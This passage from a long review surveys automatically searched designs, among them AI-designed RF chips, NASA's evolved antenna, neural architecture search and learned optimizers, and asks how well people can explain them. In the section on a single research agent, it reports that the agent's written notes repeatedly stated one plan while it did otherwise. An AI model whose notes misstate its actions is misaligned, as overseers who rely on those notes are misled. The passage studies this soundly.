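Sullivan reports that the Princeton method cut weeks of skilled work to hours. The group has since added reinforcement learning and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a layout step by step. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), a summary of Sengupta's *IEEE Spectrum* article, reports that producing a structure ready to manufacture takes about six minutes. TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026) gives the same figure for the whole process, compared with months by hand.

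The group has built and measured several amplifiers. One, cited in *K-TRAIL* (2026), keeps its maximum output power within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 GHz. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates others between 30 and 120 GHz.

Accounts differ on how these chips compare with human designs. According to Toohey, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You, a trade publication, reports that they matched the designs of experienced engineers and outperformed them in some cases. The more modest claim is easier to believe, since improving a chip on one measure often makes it worse on another.

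### What people do not understand

In Sullivan's article, Sengupta said of the shapes, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The physics is still known, because Maxwell's equations describe how the metal behaves, and a simulator solves them for any layout. When Zhou, Bannister and colleagues built their filter, the measurements closely matched the simulation. The filter passed signals up to 7 GHz with a loss of less than 0.36 decibels, or about 8% of the power, and blocked at least 99% of the power above 9.5 GHz.

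Measurement is also unusually conclusive for a passive metal structure because the structure is linear, meaning that its response to two signals together is the sum of its responses to each. If engineers measure its scattering parameters finely enough across a band of frequencies, they know how it will respond at its ports to any signal in that band. Thompson's short tests did not provide the same certainty about the tone detector, which had feedback loops. A complete amplifier is also harder to characterize by measurement because its transistors are not linear.

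People lack an account of what each region of the metal does. In a conventional matching network, an engineer can point to the inductor and say what would happen if it were longer. With a grid of apparently random tiles, the engineer can simulate a change to see its effect, but can't easily work out which change to try.

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues tried to give such an account of their filter. They moved a small glass probe over it in steps of half a tile and mapped the electric field. At frequencies that the filter lets through, the signal followed a continuous path of metal, much as it would along an ordinary transmission line, although some tiles in the path touched only at their corners. Metal across a one-tile gap from this path may act as a set of capacitors that slow the wave down. Near the cut-off frequency, standing waves appeared, and above it the energy stayed close to the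 input. The researchers found that this behaviour "somewhat" resembled that of a conventional coupled-line filter. They studied only one small filter, and several of their explanations are tentative.

### Reading and repairing the shapes

Zhou and Sengupta asked whether a language model could explain the shapes. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layouts as rows of text characters, with no calculator, code or simulator. For each layout the model had to write an equivalent circuit, a diagram of familiar elements such as inductors and capacitors that should behave like the metal. It also had to predict the impedance at five frequencies.

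They scored the predictions with the reflection coefficient,

Γ = (*Z* − 50)/(*Z* + 50)

where *Z* is the impedance in ohms. The error is the distance |ΔΓ| between the predicted and simulated values. For the matching network mentioned above, the model predicted 6.3 + *j*9.3 ohms at 40 GHz instead of 2.2 + *j*6.2, which gives an error of about 0.17. A guess of 50 ohms would have given 0.92. Over eight layouts found by genetic search, the model's average error was 0.30, against 0.76 for that guess.

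The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, apart from missing one isolated tile. Its circuits were less accurate, with features about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five networks designed for 40 GHz. It did better on five random layouts, with an average error of 0.15. Those were not designed to resemble anything, which counts against the possibility that the model recognized textbook shapes instead of analysing the metal.

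In a more practical test, Zhou and Sengupta had the model repair seven layouts that had missed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles in each, with five simulations to check its attempts. All seven layouts improved, and five met their specifications. In one layout, the model identified a large piece of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to disconnect the plate from ground and connect it to the signal path. The model predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulator gave 0.456.

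Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model with random changes or a simple search under the same limits, so five repairs out of seven don't prove that its explanations were responsible. The two-tile repair is better evidence, because the model gave a reason and a number in advance and both held up. A repair run cost about $3.60. An engineer can now get a rough, checkable explanation of many of these shapes for a few dollars, so Sengupta's remark should be read as a claim about 2025, as Humphreys's definition of opacity would suggest.

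### Prediction errors, manufacturing and reuse

The predicting network stands in for the simulator, and its errors matter more during a search than its average accuracy suggests. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues report an average error of 3.2% on layouts held back from training. But a search picks the layouts with the best predicted scores, and some of those score well only because the prediction is wrong. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) also warns that the final design depends on the predictor's accuracy at every edit. Its remedy is to use the predictor to suggest edits and the simulator to choose among them.

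In practice the damage may be small. The predictor in *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) mispredicted the antennas' working frequency by an average of 0.72 GHz in tests. Full simulations of four antennas chosen by the search showed errors below 0.2 GHz for three. One in four is a high failure rate for a finished part, but a simulation before manufacture catches the failure with little extra work.

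Manufacturing variation is harder to catch. Zhou and Sengupta write that if a chip's performance shifts after fabrication, engineers have no established way to find out why. In some of the layouts, current passes between tiles that meet only at a corner. A small error in the width of such a narrow connection could affect performance more than the same error in a broad strip, so these layouts may be more sensitive to variation than conventional ones, and a few successful prototypes cannot rule that out.

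A shape found by search is also hard to reuse, because it comes with no rule for adapting it to another frequency or another factory's metal layers. Engineers can run the search again, but they may also need a new predictor. *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026) cites work on moving a trained network from one chip technology to another, which would reduce the number of new simulations needed.

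### An evolved antenna in orbit

NASA dealt with several of these problems two decades ago on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA’s Space Technology 5 Mission*, evolved short programs that build an antenna arm with commands such as "add a wire" and "turn". They copied the arm three times to make a symmetrical antenna. Its score, which the search tried to lower, was

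*F* = *vswr* × *gain* × *outlier*

The first factor rises with the amount of signal reflected at the antenna's connection. The third counts the directions in which the signal is too weak, and the second adds up the shortfalls:

*gain* = 1 + 0.1 × sum over directions of max(0, 0.5 − *g*)

where *g* is the signal strength in a given direction, in decibels relative to a standard antenna. The mission required only 0, but Lohn and colleagues aimed for 0.5 to leave room for errors in the simulator. To allow for imprecise manufacture, they simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Thompson and Layzell's robust circuit used the same principle with real chips. The first design took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

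The simulator treated the top of the satellite as an endless metal sheet, because modelling the whole craft was too slow. This simplification made a physical test important. Lohn and colleagues built the antenna and measured it in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections. They reported that it met the requirements, although the measured reflection was slightly over the limit. They blamed the excess on the test equipment.

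NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, so the antenna had to work overhead too. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that a symmetrical four-armed antenna cannot do this because it has a dead spot directly above it. They switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because these were hard to build accurately, and ran the search again. In less than a month they had a new antenna, which passed its chamber test. It flew on 22 March 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

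In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's hand-designed pair. The comparison is not quite fair, because the contractor was aiming for a different signal pattern that the mission's managers preferred at the time.

Lohn and colleagues wrote that experts would probably not have produced the first antenna, and they did not explain what each bend contributes. The missing explanation did the mission little harm, because engineers could quickly run a new search and test the result in a chamber. But they did need to understand the general type of antenna. Without the argument from symmetry, they might have kept searching among four-armed designs that could never work.

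### The engineer's remaining work

In Sullivan's article, Sengupta gives people a similar role. The AI can produce faulty arrangements, so designers have to correct them. He wants the tools to take over routine work while people invent new things. But if nobody can understand a layout, correcting it mostly means rejecting it and searching again. Zhou and Sengupta's repair experiments suggest a better option.

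Another team, at the University of Southern California, searches across several metal layers, while the Princeton work was limited to one, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). The university says this makes the chips smaller and improves their performance. The method relies on simulation and needs no large training set, as Electronics For You reports, so it avoids the predictor's errors but takes days or weeks. Its layouts may be harder to explain, because a probe above the chip would reveal less about the buried layers.

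*TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) instead automates the engineer's usual procedure. A language model operates standard design software and, with some human help, has designed most of a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz. The transmitter consists of familiar parts, including an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bow-tie antenna, so an engineer can check that each one works as intended.

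## Neural network architectures found by search

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout, meaning which operations it has and how they connect. Physics predicts how an oddly shaped piece of metal will behave, but no comparable theory predicts a neural network's accuracy from its layout, so someone has to train each candidate. Because training is slow, most searches score candidates after far less training than the final network will receive, and this shortcut explains much of what they found.

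### A cell with six connections

Many searches look for a small unit, called a cell, and build the whole network from copies of it. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) uses a set of cells small enough to describe in full. Each cell has four nodes, which hold data, and six connections, one from each node to every later node. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, which combines each pixel with its neighbours; a 1×1 convolution, which combines the values stored at a single pixel; an average over neighbouring pixels; a plain copy; or nothing. That makes 5^6, or 15,625, possible cells, although only 6,466 are really different.

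Suppose the connections from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 4 are 3×3 convolutions, the connection from node 1 to node 4 is a copy, and the other three carry nothing. Node 4 adds up whatever reaches it, so the cell outputs its input plus a twice-convolved version of that input. This is more or less the residual block, which people designed by hand in 2015. A search can find it because the people who defined the search space took the pieces from networks that already worked.

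To score a cell, a program stacks copies of it in groups of five, with a fixed block between groups that halves the image's height and width. It trains the resulting network and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. It then alters some of the better cells, such as by swapping the operation on one connection, and repeats the process.

Researchers at Google found the NASNet cell with reinforcement learning in 2018, and the AmoebaNet cell soon afterwards with an evolutionary algorithm. Each search took thousands of GPU-days. DARTS (2019) blended all the candidate operations on every connection and used gradient descent to adjust the blend, which cut the search time to a few GPU-days. Networks built from such cells beat the best hand-designed ones on many image and language tasks, but the searches produced no explanation of why the cells were wired as they were.

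### Why the searches returned wide, shallow cells

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells from five searches. It defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from its inputs to its output. A cell's width is roughly the number of intermediate nodes fed directly by its inputs, with a node counting as half if one of its two inputs comes from another intermediate node. The DARTS cell has a width of 3.5 and a depth of 3, in a search space where the maximum width is 4 and the minimum depth is 2. The other cells also tend to be wide and shallow, though AmoebaNet's has a depth of 4.

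Shu and colleagues suspected that the way the searches scored candidates was responsible. The AmoebaNet search trained each candidate for only a few passes through the data, and DARTS never trains any candidate to the end. A cell that learns quickly therefore scores well, even if a slower one would perform better after full training.

To check this, they kept each cell's operations, rewired its connections at random, and trained the originals and the variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The original DARTS cell learned fastest, and its variants learned more slowly the deeper and narrower they were. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to learn at all. When the researchers instead kept the wiring and chose the operations at random, the speed of learning barely changed. An explanation of the searches' choices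 based on what each convolution was for would therefore have missed the wiring, which affected the speed of learning much more.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect wide cells to learn quickly. A known result about gradient descent limits the expected squared size of the gradient, which should shrink towards zero as training settles. The limit is

2(*f*₀ − *f*\*)/*H* + (*Lσ*²/*H*) × (sum of squared step sizes)

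where *f*₀ is the initial loss, *f*\* is the lowest possible loss and *H* is the sum of the step sizes. A network's layout affects *L*, which measures how abruptly the gradient can change as the weights change, and *σ*², which measures how much the gradient varies between training examples. Lower values of either allow faster and steadier learning. Shu and colleagues mapped the loss around trained networks and found smoother surfaces and less noisy gradients for the wide cells.

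They also analysed two extreme cells. In the widest, every weight matrix acts directly on the cell's input, while in the narrowest the matrices form a chain. The chain multiplies the bound on *L* for the *i*-th matrix by *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ᵢ₋₁, where *λ*ⱼ is the largest eigenvalue of the *j*-th matrix. If every *λ*ⱼ is 2, the bound for the fourth matrix is eight times as large as in the wide cell. The proof leaves out the nonlinear functions inside real cells, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

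Fast learning is an imperfect proxy for final accuracy. Shu and colleagues fully trained the popular architectures and 13 random rewirings of each. For every architecture tested except AmoebaNet, some of the random variants finished with higher accuracy. The researchers also rewired all five popular architectures to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered test error for all five on CIFAR-100, but raised it for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Every difference was smaller than one percentage point. Wide, shallow cells are therefore a sound choice but not reliably the best one, and the searches favoured them because each candidate was tested only briefly.

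### Random baselines and idle parts

One test of a search is whether its cells clearly outperform cells picked at random from the same space. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time, on one image benchmark and one language benchmark. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) tested eight methods on five datasets and found that many of them struggled to beat the average random architecture. Training tricks applied to the final network affected the reported accuracy more than the choice of architecture did, and the hand-designed overall structure mattered more than the searched cell.

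Wan, Ru and colleagues altered cells piece by piece in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2022) and found that many of the operations inside them also hardly affected accuracy. The parts that mattered followed simple patterns, such as the residual block's shortcut around a convolution. When the researchers picked cells at random but required these patterns, the cells matched or beat those found by the best published searches.

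These cells were easier to explain than they looked. Much of their accuracy came from the search space and training recipe, which people had designed before the search began. The preference for wide cells came from the short test, and some of the wiring had little function. None of this was visible in a cell's diagram or score. Researchers discovered it by rewiring cells, sampling random ones and removing parts, but only after the cells were well known. Until then, the main harm was that readers missed these explanations, because the published diagrams drew attention to details that did not matter.

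The search spaces were narrow and almost every architecture in them worked, so these results don't show that architecture search never finds anything. A broader search can fail more often, but it also has more room to find something new.

### A language model reduced to two changes

In *Primer*, So and colleagues (2021) searched for a better Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. They built their search space from basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers, which allowed a wider range of designs. The best model differed from an ordinary Transformer in several ways, but they traced most of the improvement to two of those changes.

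One change in Primer squares the output of the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. An input of 3 therefore gives 9 instead of 3. The other change adds a small convolution to the attention layers, which lets each token (a word or part of a word) mix in information from the few tokens just before it. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of a comparable standard model, according to So and colleagues.

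Anyone can add these changes to a Transformer in a few lines of code and test each one separately, without the rest of the evolved program or a complete theory of why squaring helps. In Flint's terms, the search did the construction, and So and colleagues did the factorization afterward. Their work was worthwhile because the useful part of the result was small, which they could not have known before they took the result apart.

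### ASI-ARCH and its 105 architectures

Newer searches use language models to write the architecture's code, so they need no fixed list of operations. The models also write out why each change should help. If those reasons are right, much of the opacity should disappear.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the others, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at every token. The system started from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects its memory using the error in the memory's predictions.

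In each round, a language model receives summaries of earlier designs and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human papers. It rewrites one of the ten best designs so far and states a motivation. Other models check that the idea is new and the code is sound, and the system then trains the network. Afterwards a model analyses the result, and its conclusions go into later rounds. The score is

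fitness = 1/3 × [*s*(improvement in loss) + *s*(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

where *s* is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements. The last term is a language model's rating of the design's simplicity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Late in the search, the flattened terms hardly grow any more, so the judge's opinion has more influence.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of the resulting designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours. The 105 architectures are less varied than their number suggests, because some share a name and have similar designs.

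Five finalists were trained at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The weakest finalist scored 51.11%. On average, the five beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on tests the system had used during the search, but by only 0.29 points on new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory. The gains are real but small, and someone paying for computing time might reasonably prefer DeltaNet.

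ASI-ARCH discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline, because the network probably has access to the tokens it should be predicting. This rule would also discard a genuine improvement of that size. The larger networks later went through a test that can distinguish the two cases by changing later tokens and checking that the network's processing of earlier ones stays the same.

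### Do the written reasons explain the gains?

ASI-ARCH instructs the model to write the code first and the motivation afterwards. The motivation still comes before the training run, so the model cannot fit it to the result. But the stated motivation may not be why the model made the change, and a design can succeed for other reasons.

Researchers usually test what a part contributes with an ablation, in which they remove the part, retrain the network and measure how much performance drops. ASI-ARCH's analysis step approximates this by comparing each design with its closest relatives. This needs no extra training runs, but relatives can differ in several parts at once, and small differences in score may be due to chance. The finalists combine several routers, gates and parallel paths, and without proper ablations nobody can tell which of them are unnecessary.

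The parts are mostly familiar. A language model classified 51.7% of the design ideas as drawn from human papers, 38.2% as drawn from the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% as original. Among the 105 best designs, it classified only 6.6% of the ideas as original. A specialist can therefore read these architectures much more easily than Thompson could read the tone detector, even without knowing which parts matter.

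Xu and colleagues ran one useful test of the system's general conclusions. The system summarized what the 105 designs had in common as a set of rules and applied them to three other families of models. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. The gain for GLA suggests that the rules have some value, but each figure belongs to a variant that the researchers selected. They also had no comparison group of variants written without the rules, and a capable language model might have improved GLA without them.

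### A hundred experiments, one change at a time

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a procedure that makes explanations easier to check. A single agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours improving an unusual image network, in which attention works across feature channels instead of positions in the image. It made one change per experiment, recorded its reasons beforehand, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. After a success, it nearly always proposed an ablation of the new part without being asked.

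Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.92 points over the first two stages of the project. Almost 80% of that gain (21.41 points) came from the first change the agent kept, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block. This layer is a standard part of Transformers that the starting network lacked. A reader who saw only the final architecture and the total improvement could easily have credited most of the gain to a less standard change.

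Even this attribution depends on when it is measured. The feedforward layers appeared to contribute 21 points of accuracy earlier in the search, but accuracy fell by only 1.07 points when the agent removed them from a later, much better version. By then, other parts of the network could probably do much of the same work. An ablation therefore measures how much a component contributes to a particular version of the network.

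Some conclusions also did not hold at a larger scale. Removing drop-path, a technique that randomly skips parts of a network during training, improved results by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 but worsened them by 0.60 points with a larger network on CIFAR-100. The agent did not recheck its findings until people told it to retune at the new scale.

The agent's written intentions were a poor guide to its actions. Near the end of the project, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation on the current best design. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the procedure more than the model, because a rule that keeps only immediate improvements favors small steps. They studied one run of one agent, so how often this happens is unknown. In this run, an overseer who relied on the notes would have expected a change of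 direction long before it came.

### Sixteen agents and a new memory

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) went further in requiring reasons that could turn out wrong. The researchers gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or the design of computer caches. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change and had to name a result that would count against its idea. Two other agents reviewed the proposal before the team used any compute on it. The team trained and scored 63 candidates of about 150 million parameters each, using the same amount of compute for every candidate.

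The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent human design that stores its memory in a matrix. What the matrix returns depends on the current query. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector that contributes the same information to every query. At each token, the matrix and the vector together predict a value. The network corrects the vector first and then corrects the matrix using the error that remains:

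remaining error = (1 − *c*²*β*/*κ*) × original error

Here *c* is the weight given to the vector, *β* is the average of a set of gates between 0 and 1, and *κ* is a scaling factor.

The mechanism fits on a page of equations, and its history is just as clear. One agent introduced the vector, and a second added a learned reference point for it. An agent with a background in adaptive filtering then rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but worsened common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Another agent suggested that shared information should have priority, reversed the order, and produced CFDN.

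This reversal is the closest thing to a test of the agents' explanation, and the result was what they expected. The equation gives some reason for caution, though. At the start of training, *c*² is 1/128 and *κ* is 1, so correcting the vector first removes less than 1% of the error that would otherwise reach the matrix. Training can increase that share, but the design keeps it below about 16%. An effect of this size could still matter over thousands of tokens, but it could also be hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs, and the researchers used only one random seed.

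The retrieval score, which measures whether a model can find a fact hidden in a long text, raises a more serious doubt. To save time during the search, the evaluator gave the model the first token of the answer, and then the correct earlier tokens at each further step. In the full test, the model has to write the answer by itself.

| Measure | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, quick test used in the search, 150 million parameters | 28.91% | 50.00% |
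| Retrieval, full test, 150 million parameters | 25.79% | 29.76% |
| Retrieval, full test, 1.3 billion parameters | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Common-sense reasoning, full test, 1.3 billion parameters | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Error on Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better), 1.3 billion parameters | 16.05 | 15.74 |

CFDN's gain shrank from 21 points in the quick test to 4 points in the full one, and to less than half a point in the larger model. On the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the small CFDN model scored 98.44% on the quick version but only 1.00% on the full one, where GDN2 scored 19.20%. The larger CFDN model did not have this weakness and scored 99.60% on the full version. As with the short training runs of the older searches, the proxy steered the search towards designs that did well on the proxy itself. CFDN seems to be a modest improvement at the larger scale,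 but the agents chose it partly on quick-test results that the full test did not confirm.

Liu and colleagues ran several controlled comparisons, but these varied the team of agents and the objective, not the parts of the architecture. The best score in the search was 1.04 with the full team, 0.54 when the agents had no scientific backgrounds, 0.56 when they lost their private notes between rounds, and 0.76 when they simply took turns. These results can help people build a better team of agents, but they don't show why CFDN works.

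To test that, researchers could train CFDN without the vector, with the vector and matrix corrected at the same time, and with the matrix corrected first. At the small scale, each training run would take about as much compute as one round of the search. With three random seeds for each of these versions and for CFDN itself, the experiment would take about 12 runs, compared with 63 for the search. That seems worthwhile to learn which part to keep, and the agents could do the work.

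### Searching for interpretable networks

Researchers could reward interpretability during the search instead of explaining the network afterwards. Carmichael and colleagues did this with the 15,625 cells described earlier. Their search has two objectives, accuracy and a score they call introspectability, and it favours the designs that no other design beats on both.

To compute introspectability, they show the network many images of one class and record the average activation of every neuron. They repeat this for each class and compare the results:

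introspectability = average over all pairs of classes of (1 − cosine similarity)

If a network has two neurons whose average activations are (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs, the cosine similarity is 6/10, so the distance is 0.4. If only the first neuron responded to cats and only the second to dogs, the distance would be 1. A high score means that different classes activate the network in different patterns.

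On CIFAR-10, adding this objective raised the highest introspectability in the population from 0.328 to 0.552. The best accuracy barely changed (87.9% compared with 87.7%), but the median fell from 84.3% to 74.6% because the search kept many inaccurate designs with well-separated classes. On the harder image sets, some designs scored high on introspectability but classified no better than chance.

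The score has practical uses. Carmichael and colleagues gave 20% of the images wrong labels, then used the activation patterns to look for the errors. They found clearly more of them with networks that had high introspectability. These networks also made it easier to tell which of their predictions were likely to be wrong.

But a network can separate classes without being understandable. The patterns for cats and dogs could be far apart even if no one could say what any neuron responds to. The measure also doesn't explain why one wiring suits a task better than another, which Shu and colleagues had to answer by experiment. The score is also easy to inflate. Carmichael and colleagues point out that someone could raise it without affecting the output by adding useless blocks at the end of a network. A search under enough pressure to raise the score might find the same trick. The connection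 cost that Clune, Mouret and Lipson used is cruder, but it at least acts on the structure that people want to understand.

ASI-ARCH also tries to include readability in the score by having its judge rate designs partly on simplicity and elegance. The ratings rose throughout the search, but the finalists have more paths and gates than DeltaNet, and nobody tested whether human engineers find the highly rated designs easier to understand.

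The word "interpretable" can also refer to the search instead of the network. *Building Optimal Neural Architectures using Interpretable Knowledge* (Mills, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor on architectures whose performance is already known. The predictor learns to give larger internal values to better architectures. It builds each architecture's value from the values of its parts, so every part also gets an importance score. Using only 68 variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion as training data, the method assembled a new variant that filled in missing areas of pictures better than any of the 68.

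Engineers can use importance scores of this kind to decide where to look, and might have found the idle parts of the older cells much sooner with them. But the scores reflect only which parts tend to appear in good architectures. A useless part that often accompanies a useful one can score highly, so an engineer has to remove it and retrain the network to find out whether it contributes.

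## Optimizers and reinforcement learning rules found by search

An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's weights during training. It helps determine every weight in the finished model but, unlike the architecture, is not part of that model. Some searches for better optimizers produce another neural network, which is hard to read, while others produce a short program.

At each training step, a program measures the model's loss on some examples and calculates the gradient *g*, the rate at which the loss would rise if a weight *x* increased. Gradient descent moves the weight the other way, in proportion to a learning rate *α*. Gradient descent with momentum also keeps a velocity *v* for each weight:

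*v* ← *βv* + *g*

*x* ← *x* − *αv*

Suppose *β* is 0.9. If the gradient stays at 1, the velocity rises from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 10, so the weight speeds up in one direction. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the velocity only swings between about 0.5 and −0.5. Adam, the most common starting point for modern optimizers, also divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

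### An optimizer that is itself a network

People designed momentum and Adam, and they can say what each symbol is for. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network *F* and a longer memory:

*h* ← *F*(*h*, *g*)

*x* ← *x* + *w* · *h*

Here *h* is a list of numbers, and the output weights *w* turn that list into a change in *x*. Momentum is the special case where *h* is a single number and *F* is the sum above.

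Training such an optimizer takes two loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model for a fixed number of steps. The outer loop measures how well the model trained, for example by the average loss during the run, and adjusts the numbers in *F* and *w* to improve the next run. The inner loop then starts again with a new model.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained optimizers in this way and then tried to find out how they worked. They used an inner loop of 200 steps and made 5,000 outer adjustments, each based on 32 inner runs, so each optimizer practised on 160,000 training runs. That is affordable only if the runs are tiny. They chose four tasks:

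- Linear regression, where the loss is a simple bowl whose shape varies from problem to problem.
- The Rosenbrock function, (1 − *x*)² + 100(*y* − *x*²)², which has a curved valley and a single lowest point.
- A small network with 8,577 weights that separates two interlocking crescents of points.
- An image network with 82,250 weights that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

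For comparison, they tuned momentum, Adam and a related method, RMSProp, by trying 2,500 settings of each on every task. The learned optimizers had a lower average loss on all four tasks. A fast start improves this average, so momentum had the worse average on linear regression even though it kept lowering the loss late in the run.

### Reading the small optimizers

The researchers first froze the optimizer's memory in one state and plotted how far it would move a weight for a range of gradients. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

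Their second tool came from the study of dynamical systems, whose next state follows from the present one. If an optimizer keeps receiving the same gradient, its memory may settle at a resting point. Near that point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, which splits into independent parts that are much easier to study.

**Momentum.** With the gradient held at zero, each independent part *j* of the memory follows the rule

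*v_j* ← *β_j v_j* + *α_j g* + constant

This is the momentum formula, apart from the constant. A network with many parts could use many kinds of momentum at once, but on the Rosenbrock task a single part dominated. The clearest case was an optimizer for linear regression that had not finished training. Its main part had the best possible *β* and learning rate for momentum, and that part behaved almost exactly like the whole network when run alone.

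Engineers often use clipping to limit the effect of very large gradients, so that one bad step cannot ruin a run. The plots for the learned optimizers flattened at both ends, which has the same effect. Gradients reached the flat region more often in the Rosenbrock task than in linear regression, where few were large enough.

Engineers also change the learning rate on a schedule as training proceeds. The researchers started the optimizer from its initial state and fed it only zero gradients. Its memory still drifted towards its resting point, and on the way the slope of the plot rose and then fell. The optimizers for linear regression and MNIST therefore contained a schedule that ran regardless of the gradients.

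**Adaptation.** Holding the gradient at other values gave a different resting point for each value, and on the first three tasks these points formed an S-shaped curve. Towards the ends of the curve, where the gradients were largest, the plot became shallower. Several large gradients in a row therefore make the optimizer take smaller steps. RMSProp has a similar effect, but it divides by the recent size of the gradient, so this mechanism was new.

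Much of what looked mysterious was thus a mixture of familiar techniques. The explanation was least complete for MNIST, the most realistic task. There, the plot bent back for large gradients instead of just flattening, so a larger gradient could produce a smaller step. This happened in every optimizer the researchers trained for the task, and they could not say what it was for. The MNIST optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers, but they could not establish what caused the difference. Even on the simpler tasks, they could not fully explain how the mechanisms worked together.

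### VeLO: more capable and less understood

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled up the same idea. Its outer loop used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and a huge variety of small training tasks. VeLO assigns a recurrent network with 512 units to each block of the model's weights. This network generates the parameters of a second network, with only four units per layer, which calculates the change in each weight.

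VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in its main test, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. The user only has to specify the number of training steps.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of VeLO like the one Maheswaranathan and colleagues made of their small optimizers. Metz and colleagues leave that to future work and write that understanding what VeLO does "is currently difficult". They did describe its observable behaviour. Its steps grow at the start of a run and shrink later, and their size can differ by a factor of a million between parts of the same model. The loss also drops sharply just before the planned end of the run.

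The earlier tools would not transfer easily to VeLO. Plots of one gradient against one weight change reveal less about an optimizer whose inputs also include the loss, averages over whole blocks of weights, and the fraction of training completed. That fraction changes at every step, so VeLO's memory may never settle at a fixed point that researchers could study.

Its failures came mostly in conditions unlike those it had practised on:

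- **Large models.** VeLO fell behind ordinary optimizers above about 500 million parameters. With a language model of 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned competitor that saw a quarter as much data per step.
- **Long runs.** Its performance deteriorated towards 200,000 steps. On one chemistry task, runs longer than that gave worse results than shorter ones.
- **Continued training.** When VeLO took over a partly trained model, the loss jumped. *HUB* (2023) describes the same weakness in fine-tuning, because VeLO disrupts the existing weights as though training were starting from scratch.
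- **Reinforcement learning.** With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.
- **Training its successor.** Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a new copy of itself, and the process broke down after about 500 steps.

An independent test was also less favourable to VeLO than the original results. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. The table gives the final training loss for VeLO and two of the five.

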